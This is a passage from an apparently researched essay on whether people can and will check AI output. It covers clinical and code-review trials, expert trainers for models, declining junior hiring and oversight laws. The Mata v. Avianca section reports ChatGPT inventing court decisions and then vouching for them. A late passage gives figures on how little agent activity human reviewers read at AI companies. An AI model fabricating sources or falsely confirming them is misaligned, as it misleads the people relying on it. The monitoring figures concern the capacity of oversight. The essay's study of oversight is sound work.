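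In other trials, doctors also did better with help from language models but still didn't surpass the AI. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in which 67 senior doctors and 25 trainees decided how to manage five complex cases. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that the doctors with GPT-4 also took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. It reports a similar result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI helped doctors whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

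These comparisons are against the AI's score on cases with known answers. In a clinic, someone still has to notice when the patient's notes are incomplete or the model has answered the wrong question, which the trials don't measure.

### Programmers and lawyers

Experiments with programmers provide less evidence on planted errors in AI advice. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Some revisions were wrong, and the researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. Developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

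That result seems to conflict with what reviewers say about themselves. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained at the end of a review, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The survey covered real pull requests and the experiment covered single revisions, so both results could be right. But reviewers' intention to be strict is weak evidence that they catch more errors.

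AI advice can also narrow a reviewer's search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted 48 faults into small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Some developers started with a review written by GPT-4. They kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but no greater number of serious ones. GPT-4 is now old, and a better AI reviewer would direct developers to better places. But developers who relied on it would still tend to miss what it missed, so their errors would be more closely correlated with the AI's.

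*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code as subjects for future controlled studies.

For lawyers, the evidence comes mostly from court records. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that by April 2026 had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations, involving 509 attorneys, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found that the number of incidents was growing each year, despite court sanctions and predictions that newer models would invent fewer cases.

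The attorneys who cited invented court cases in their filings probably hadn't looked them up, whereas the doctors in Pakistan spent over an hour on their cases and were still misled. The records show that qualified professionals don't always make even an easy check, despite the threat of punishment. They don't include a detection rate, because nobody counts the fabricated citations that lawyers remove before filing.

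Software could do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues tested models on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors, and GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten warnings were false. A lawyer using the tool would have fewer citations to look up, but would still have to check everything it flagged.

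### Why experience helps, and where it fails

In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to rate a mammogram correctly when the AI's advice was wrong. A study of nearly 800 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, suggests why. In the study, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, participants used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. When the tool was wrong, its explanations cut the accuracy of people without medical training by about 21%. The accuracy of experienced primary care doctors held steady, and medical students deferred to the tool more than the doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks experts test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

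An expert's ability to catch AI errors is limited by what she already knows. A doctor will reject a wrong answer that contradicts something she has seen many times, but she has less to test it against if it concerns a rare disease or comes with a source that appears to settle the matter. Nearly half of the doctors in Chanda's study had at least ten years' experience after specialist training, yet the group gave up most of its correct answers when a citation seemed to contradict them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Selective review also sends experts the harder cases.

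Direct knowledge of the facts may help more than general expertise. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor reviewing such a note was usually in the room and knows what the patient said. Omissions are harder for her to catch than misstatements, because nothing on the page looks wrong. A reviewer who wasn't there, such as a senior colleague approving a whole clinic's notes, would have to spot both from the text alone.

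### What improves detection

An organisation can't tell whether its reviewers are above the threshold unless it measures them. Margondai and colleagues recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, which can also be used to test automated monitors. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60%, give or take 14 points. The planted errors need to include omissions and plausible mistakes, or the test will overstate her detection rate. Somebody also has to remove them before the documents go out. To measure how often she makes correct outputs wrong, the organisation needs many outputs it knows to be correct, since a 1% rate produces only about ten cases in a thousand.

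Planting errors might improve detection as well as measure it. Reviewers who know there are errors to find have a reason to keep looking, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study looked harder when their AI was worse. None of the trials above tests this directly.

Reviewing only selected outputs can make checking useful even when the AI is very accurate. In the example with an error rate of 0.5%, reviewing all 1,000 outputs caught 3 errors and spoiled about 10 good outputs. If a filter picks out 100 outputs that contain 4 of the 5 errors, the error rate among them is 4%, and the reviewer catches 2.4 errors on average and spoils about one good output.

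Chanda and colleagues found a signal that could serve as such a filter. On a subset of 192 questions, doctors judged that CORA's sources did not support about a fifth of its answers. Based on the published percentages, those answers included 13 of CORA's 24 errors. A reviewer who saw only the unsupported answers would miss the other 11 errors, which had citations that looked fine. Doctors also had to spend time reading the sources to sort the answers.

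Reviewers seem to do better if they form a view before seeing the AI's. In the *Nature Medicine* study, both lay people and doctors deferred more when they saw the recommendation first, especially doctors who also saw an explanation. Forming a view first doesn't always prevent wrong deferral, since Chanda's doctors had all committed to an answer and still abandoned correct ones. It also adds work, because a doctor who has to diagnose every case before seeing the AI's diagnosis does her old job in full and then has to read the AI's answer.

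Telling reviewers where to look may help them catch AI errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice's accuracy, generated by three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

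That is a useful gain, since planted errors had lowered doctors' scores in the Pakistan trial by about 14 points. The design doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. The researchers planted these errors, and other models may detect them more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. A green light on a wrong answer could do as much harm as a citation that seems to support the answer.

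The evidence that explanations help is weaker. *AI Consilium* reports that Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI, and that the clinicians' accuracy fell even when they saw pictures showing the basis for the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues find in their latest update that people gain more from generative AI when it gives explanations. But this gain is measured against people working alone, so it could come from explanations that make people agree with a mostly correct AI, which would raise their scores without helping them catch its mistakes. In the same analysis, the combined results of people and AI compared more favourably with those of the better partner when each handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across experiments that differed in other ways.

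Giving reviewers more time is the obvious remedy and the least tested, but time alone is not enough. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. Reviewers also need time when the AI support is good. When Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review that correctly listed every planted fault, those developers took as long as developers with no help, because they still had to understand the code to confirm each comment.

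## Whether enough experienced people are hired and trained

Even developers who had a correct list of every planted fault had to understand the code before they could confirm one. Learning to do that takes years, so a firm that wants more reviewers has to hire them from other employers or train its own. AI companies now pay for a lot of expert work, but mostly for tuning, in which experts change the model rather than check any particular customer's output.

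### How experts tune a model

The simplest method is demonstration. A tax lawyer writes the answer she would give a client, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. Comparisons take her less time, because she only reads two of the model's answers and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a second model that gives every answer a score. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

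**chance that the expert prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))**

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, an expert is expected to prefer A 73% of the time, or 88% of the time if the lead is two points. Training first adjusts the scores to fit experts' choices, then adjusts the original model to produce answers that score well.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that chatbots trained on human ratings were good at sounding clever but not reliable enough to be of much use. It says that more than a year before it was published, people in the industry grew increasingly worried that the technology's progress would level off.

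A model can attempt a software engineering problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass, without an expert reading any of them, because a program can check whether the code runs. Little other work gives such clear feedback. For example, there is no objective test of whether a financial analysis is good. AI developers have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rules for grading models' work.

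The grading rules for a memo about selling a house might award three points for the right tax rate and two for noticing that the owner lived abroad, and deduct five for an invented citation. An AI grader can apply them to any number of attempts. If the lawyer spends four hours on the task and its rules, and the model attempts it 1,000 times, her time comes to about 14 seconds per attempt. She can also help build a test environment, such as an imitation law office with a mailbox and client files, and specify what an agent should have done by the end.

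Checkable rewards remove much of the work of rating individual answers, but experts have to write the checks. Lopopolo's team made the same change from validation to tuning with its rules for code.

### The market for expert trainers

Mercor, founded in 2023, began by matching technology companies with engineers abroad. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as similar brokers, which supply coders, lawyers and investment bankers to companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

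Mercor pays over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week, according to a post on its blog, *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026). These company figures are unaudited and work out at about $470 a week per contractor. A recruiter's advertisement that led one writer to Mercor offered copywriting from $45 an hour. At that rate, the average contractor would work about ten hours a week, and all 30,000 together would do the work of about 7,800 full-time employees. Lawyers and doctors presumably earn more per hour, so the full-time equivalent would be smaller.

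The market is growing very quickly. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025 and $34.6 million at the end of 2024. These estimates are of gross revenue, before Mercor pays its experts. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. His company sells that knowledge, so his forecast needs independent support.

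Mercor does not seem to be short of candidates. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats the company's claim to have more than five million experts in its network, or well over 100 for each expert active in a typical week. Bianet cites a claimed acceptance rate of 1% to 2%. Some of the five million may not be very expert, but the ratio is no sign that AI developers have run out of people to tune their models.

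Many of those people need the money. Katya, the writer who answered the advertisement, had lost her content-marketing work to AI. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading rules, each of which took hours. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Bianet describes a communications expert whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over it, while the number of people on the project tripled. A grader who loses pay for running over time has the same reason to skim as a translator paid a low rate per word.

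The growth in specialist work has not protected general annotators, who label images or rate everyday conversations. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, reports that the outsourcing firm Sama laid off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi in April after Meta ended its contract there. Workers blame a newspaper exposé about private footage from Meta's smart glasses, after which managers looked for the leaker. The layoffs don't show that specialists or software replaced these workers.

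### Whether the demand lasts

An expert who writes down what she knows may be helping to abolish her own job. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. In their model, what AI systems can draw on grows in two ways:

**growth of knowledge = research + capture rate × hours of expert work**

The capture rate is how efficiently digital systems record what experts do. Validating a model's output helps train it, as tuning does, because each correction a reviewer makes can become a training example. Experts are paid more because they can handle unusual cases, but each case they resolve on the record makes similar cases slightly less unusual for the model.

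Catalini and colleagues expect experts to go on selling their knowledge to developers, even though they would be better off as a group if they all refused. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 100 pension specialists know the same rules of thumb, and a developer will pay any one of them $5,000 to write the rules down. If one accepts, each of the 100 loses $20,000 in future fees, so the group gives up $2 million for $5,000. But each specialist expects that somebody else will accept, in which case she loses the $20,000 anyway and might as well take the $5,000.

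The equation treats every hour of expert work as equally informative, even when an expert is explaining a rule for the hundredth time, so it can't be used to predict when developers will stop buying that work. Diminishing returns seem more realistic. Suppose a model lacks 1,000 points of know-how, and each month its developer pays experts to write down a tenth of what it still lacks.

| Points that experts write down in a month | At the start | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
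|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field never changes | 100 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| The field adds 50 new points a month | 100 | 64 | 54 | 50 |

The work for experts runs out if their field never changes, but if the field keeps producing new laws, products or diseases, the work falls by half and then continues indefinitely. In both cases, buying in the first months is higher than the lasting demand.

Mercor's growth doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Total spending can rise every year even if developers eventually stop needing each profession, as long as they keep moving on to new ones. The number of hours developers bought each year from a single profession, such as tax law, would be more informative.

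Foody argues that demand for experts will last because ordinary companies will each want agents that suit their work, and can train them from open models "with a fraction of the resources" that leading developers need. This is plausible because company rules are private and change often. But small projects each need fewer experts, and a firm may well use its existing employees.

Mercor and its rivals also depend on experience that other employers paid for. Katya had worked as a journalist and a marketer before she trained a model, and the supply of people like her depends on whether employers still hire beginners.

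### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on beginners is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its November 2022 level instead of 110%).

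The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* compares the 19% shortfall with 13% last year, but the 13% came from a different method. By the current method, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points, not six.

Experienced workers show no comparable employment gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that the kind of knowledge an occupation relies on explains the difference. Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced people's employment rose in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice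 and mentoring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the pattern they describe. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

Other researchers report "seniority-biased" change, in which a technology favours experienced workers over beginners rather than graduates over non-graduates. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who found that firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22%, starting in 2023. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that the number of workers under 30 in occupations exposed to AI fell, while the number of graduates rose. Real hourly earnings rose for graduates and for people aged 30 to 49, but not for those under 30. Unemployment among graduates from these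 occupations also rose, so experience and education did not fully protect workers.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage. They used the US government's household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so the study compared the summer of 2026 only with earlier summers. The rate was 7.3%, within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by almost two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

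Both results can be right. A graduate who takes a warehouse job because she can't find work as a junior analyst isn't working in the exposed occupation, but she isn't unemployed either. Fairlie and Wu's finding is good news about graduates' employment, but the payroll data matter more for the supply of future reviewers, because warehouse work doesn't teach people to check financial models. Fairlie and Wu also warn that AI may affect the graduates of 2027 and later more than those of 2026.

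### Remote work as the alternative explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute much of the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Senior staff can't easily supervise beginners they rarely see, and those beginners learn more slowly, so firms have less reason to hire them. It is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to remote work and how much to AI, because both affect mostly the same occupations. Software developers rank high in exposure to both and electricians rank low, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

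Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, each was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in high-exposure occupations relative to low-exposure ones. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that by 2025 about one in twenty financial analyst hires had switched from a junior to a senior, relative to carpenter hires.

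Because the correlation is so high, the analysis depends heavily on the few occupations that rank high on one measure and low on the other. It could also identify the wrong cause if exposure to AI is measured less accurately than the scope for remote work. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations and concluded that the measurement error would have to be implausibly large for this to happen.

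The timing also supports them. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Harvard's David Deming points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT existed. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed found companies less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Joshua Mask's research, described by Temple University (2026), found lower earnings for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

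Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains when they control for remote work. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026 and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work wouldn't explain. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025 and measure the mix of new hires, not how many young people have jobs. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline, and AI may account for more of the recent widening, but nobody has shown how much.

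The fall in the number of junior staff matters for future oversight whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is responsible, employers can bring beginners and their mentors together more often. Research that Lambert and Schindler cite found that engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback, with the largest gains in code quality among younger and newer staff. More time in the office won't help much if AI now does the work that beginners used to practise on.

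### Fewer juniors does not mean more reviewers

These figures may only show that firms are employing fewer juniors, not that they are replacing them with experienced people who check AI. If a firm with 100 juniors and 100 seniors lets the number of juniors fall to 80, seniors rise from 50% to 56% of its staff without the firm hiring any. The junior share of hires, which Lambert and Schindler measure, can also fall without firms hiring more seniors.

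If AI were creating many new jobs for experienced reviewers, we would expect employment of experienced people to grow faster in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't report such a surge. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample. But employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people use AI mainly to complement their own work, which may include some checking.

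Payroll records don't show what people do at work. Senior staff may be spending more of the week on review, as many developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said they were. They may also be doing work that juniors used to do. In *AI Needs to Help Young Workers*, Khurana (2026) writes from his experience of corporate AI projects that existing staff use AI to do more entry-level work, so firms never create the new positions. This is one columnist's impression, but it would produce the same employment figures as a large increase in reviewing.

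### How the supply of experts could run down

Lawyers learn to judge contracts partly by drafting dull ones and having a senior colleague correct them. If AI drafts the dull ones, firms save money now and may have nobody able to judge contracts in fifteen years. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. Their equation for it is:

**change in experience = δ × education^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × experience**

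Here δ is the speed of learning, γ is the weight on education, σ is how closely simulated practice resembles real practice, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* is the rate at which experience is lost. Because the formula multiplies education by practice, more time in lectures can only partly make up for less time at work.

If γ is 0.5 and a beginner's routine work falls from 40 hours a week to 10, with no simulated practice, experience eventually settles at half its former level. To restore it by simulation with a σ of 0.6, she would need 50 hours of practice a week to replace the 30 lost hours of work. She would also lose her wages for those 30 hours, since employers seldom pay people to practise.

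The equation counts only routine work and simulation as practice, so time spent checking AI adds nothing to experience. But a trainee who examines an AI-drafted contract, marks what she thinks is wrong and then hears from a senior colleague whether she was right is surely learning something. Wu (2026), one of the paper's three authors, recommends "supervised verification apprenticeships" in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a public meeting in California. These are almost exactly this kind of training. If they work, the loop is easier to escape than the equation suggests.

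Any shortage would take a long time to appear. Imagine a profession with 1,000 entrants a year, who become competent reviewers after ten years and work for another twenty, so that it has 20,000 reviewers. If entry permanently drops by a fifth, the number of reviewers stays the same for ten years, then falls by 200 a year until it reaches 16,000 in year thirty. The drop in junior hiring since 2022 therefore can't explain a shortage of highly experienced reviewers today, and the absence of a shortage wouldn't show that enough new people are being hired and trained.

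The loop also depends on employers being free to stop hiring beginners. American radiology has kept adding training posts, as the earlier comparison of fields showed. Where hiring beginners is a commercial decision, each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. Lambert and Schindler cite an experiment by Pallais in which hiring a novice revealed how able she was. She could then use that information to get a better job elsewhere, so the firm that took a risk on her did not get the benefit, and firms hired fewer beginners than would have been best for everyone.

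### Do experts lose skills they already have?

Even if enough people become experts, they may lose the ability to work without AI once they rely on it, and a reviewer who needs AI to see a fault can't catch the faults that AI misses. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues summarise. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several medical centres introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before.

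Critics object that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The study included only nineteen doctors and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Critics also argue that a real loss of skill should have reduced the number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, but neither declined significantly.

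If doctors found adenomas in 35% of high-risk patients and 15% of low-risk ones, the share of high-risk patients would have to fall from 67% to 37% for a change in patients to explain the whole drop in detection. Someone would probably have noticed a shift that large, but a smaller one combined with hurried examinations might explain the drop. A randomised trial of the same class of AI had also found no improvement in detection, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would have come to depend on it.

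Other hospitals should follow up on the study's warning, but it is weak evidence that AI erodes skill. It also tests only part of the worry about juniors. The doctors already knew how to do colonoscopies, so the study can show how fast existing skills fade but not whether beginners acquire them.

Aviation has a longer record. According to Margondai and colleagues, 2014 work by Casner and colleagues suggests that automation leaves pilots' hand-flying largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Those are the skills an overseer needs most. Airline pilots already rehearse emergencies regularly in simulators, so retraining apparently doesn't prevent the problem completely. It may help more if pilots have to diagnose unfamiliar failures instead of performing a drill they expect.

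Few offices have anything comparable, but a hospital could have its doctors do some procedures without AI every month and track how many growths they find. This would maintain their skill and show whether it was slipping.

Earlier tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills instead of eroding them. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can produce the whole argument. It is not yet known whether this difference matters.

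### Can AI train people faster?

AI might also shorten the time it takes to become an expert. Khurana mentions a study of customer-support workers in which AI raised the productivity of novices and less skilled workers most. This doesn't establish that the novices learned the job, because they had AI helping them do it. To test that, researchers would have to take the AI away and see whether the novices still did better than workers with the same time in the job who had not used it.

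Catalini and colleagues expect more from simulation, arguing that AI can generate realistic practice cases suited to each learner, well beyond what a beginner would meet by chance at work. They offer no trial results, but the mechanism makes sense, especially where real feedback is slow. A trainee auditor may wait years to discover that she missed a fraud. If she trained on old accounts whose outcomes her firm already knows, she could examine fifty companies in a few months and check each answer the same day.

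Organisations can measure reviewers by planting errors for them to find, and these errors would also work as training material. An experienced lawyer could insert faults into thirty of a hundred AI-drafted contracts, and a trainee could check them all and find out at once which faults she had missed. She would learn to spot only the kinds of faults somebody had thought of, so she would still need real cases and a mentor to discuss them with.

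Mentors are the hardest part to supply. In Lambert and Schindler's model, every junior takes up a fraction of a senior's time. If that fraction is 20%, a team of ten seniors with five trainees loses the equivalent of one senior, a tenth of its review capacity. The trainees may make up for the lost time within a few years, but the backlog exists now, so the firms with the greatest shortage of reviewers will be the most tempted to stop training new ones.

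## Laws and liability rules that require human review

A firm that is short of reviewers can usually review less. But where a law requires a person to check an AI's work, the firm has to keep someone in that job even if a machine could do it equally well. Such laws could sustain demand for experts, or they could make review an empty formality, as pessimists expect.

### What the EU requires for high-risk systems

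The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most everyday uses, such as writing software or answering customers' emails, are in neither annex.

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

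The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Otherwise they are free to organise their own staff.

Neither article sets a general review share or a minimum time per case. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system (a "switch," in Baum and Laux's terms), not one who is present for each decision (a "gate"). Suppose a lender's AI scores 10,000 loan applications a month. Spending 15 minutes on each file would take 2,500 hours, while two full-time monitors would work about 320. Article 14 doesn't rule out relying on the monitors, provided that this suits the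 risks and they can intervene effectively.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less if the same resemblance fools both people. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained reviewers catch some false matches, but a smaller fraction when the software is set more strictly. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, and the ones that remain are harder to spot.

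The two-person rule does not apply to police and border authorities where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. For identifications made from recordings, Article 26 still forbids the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the system's output. This requirement is much weaker than two separate checks.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore install a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never have to meet these duties, provided the tool's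 design did not change significantly. The regulation also replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. The AI Act can't explain much of the human review taking place now, although firms may be hiring overseers in preparation.

### Review as an alternative to a label

Another part of the Act, Article 50, already gives publishers a reason to pay for expert review. Since 2 August 2026, it has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Publishers can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

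In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar, approving the text after a glance or leaving the review to software does not count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the publisher loses the exemption. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

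Under these guidelines, a publisher with a flawless automated fact-checker would still need a human reviewer to qualify, but it can always use the label instead. For example, a news site that publishes 200 AI-written summaries a day would need 50 hours of staff time a day to check each one for 15 minutes, while a label costs almost nothing. The site will pay for the checks only if it expects the label to drive away enough readers or advertisers to justify the expense, or if it wants the checks for other reasons.

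The guidelines are also less demanding in places than the definition suggests. In one of their examples of sufficient review, a public official approves an AI-generated safety warning before its release, with no mention of what the official checked. An inspector would presumably apply the general definition and ask for evidence of fact-checking, but the guidelines set no minimum review time or error detection rate.

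### American rules on decisions and developers

California has gone further in healthcare, where insurers can't substitute a label for expert review. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. However accurate the software becomes, a licensed clinician who is competent in the clinical issues must make the decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances.

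The amount of work the law creates depends on how many requests insurers want to refuse. The law restricts the use of AI to deny, delay or change care, so an insurer can probably let software approve routine requests. If software approves 90,000 of 100,000 requests and clinicians spend ten minutes on each of the rest, they work about 1,670 hours. Reviewing all 100,000 requests would take them ten times as long. An insurer could also reduce the hours by refusing fewer requests.

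In September 2026 California also banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire people. The value of such a ban depends on what a manager must do to comply. Each case may take hours if she has to gather her own evidence. But if she only has to click "approve", the ban has the loophole that Green found in older policies on automated decisions.

Other rules provide for outside scrutiny of AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. Some developers have also made voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

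These evaluators would have plenty to examine. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from the companies' own disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside those companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read about one in every one to two million. Even if each transcript took an hour to read, 50 a week would be little more than one full-time job.

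Pistillo and colleagues want a federal task force to set a common standard for reporting such figures, because companies now disclose them voluntarily and use their own measures. They work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems and might gain from rules of this kind, but the figures come from the developers. Audits would create skilled work, though probably not much. An auditor examines a developer's systems and procedures, so the hours depend mainly on the number of developers and need not rise even if use of their models grows tenfold.

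### A lawyer's duty to check

Courts enforce the clearest personal duty to check AI's work. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. Hundreds of lawyers have still filed citations invented by AI.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, shows how the duty works. Roberto Mata was suing an airline over an injury, and his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and wrote a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca did not look up the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which answered that one of the cases was real and generated text for the invented decisions.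 The two lawyers filed this text and stood by it for weeks.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate, and that neither LoDuca's reliance on Schwartz nor Schwartz's reliance on ChatGPT met that duty.

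A fine of that size gives lawyers little reason to check citations. Suppose a lawyer takes 100 minutes to look up 20 citations, at a cost of $500. If 5% of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented case and a $5,000 fine always follows, skipping the check costs $250 on average. Lawyers must also consider their reputation and their clients, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the citations, but the number of incidents still kept growing.

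The duty also doesn't guarantee much work for lawyers, since they can delegate a growing share of the checking to software while remaining fully responsible for the result. Software could search a database and confirm in seconds that all 20 cited cases exist, but the lawyer would still have to judge whether they support her argument.

### Permission to act without a doctor's approval

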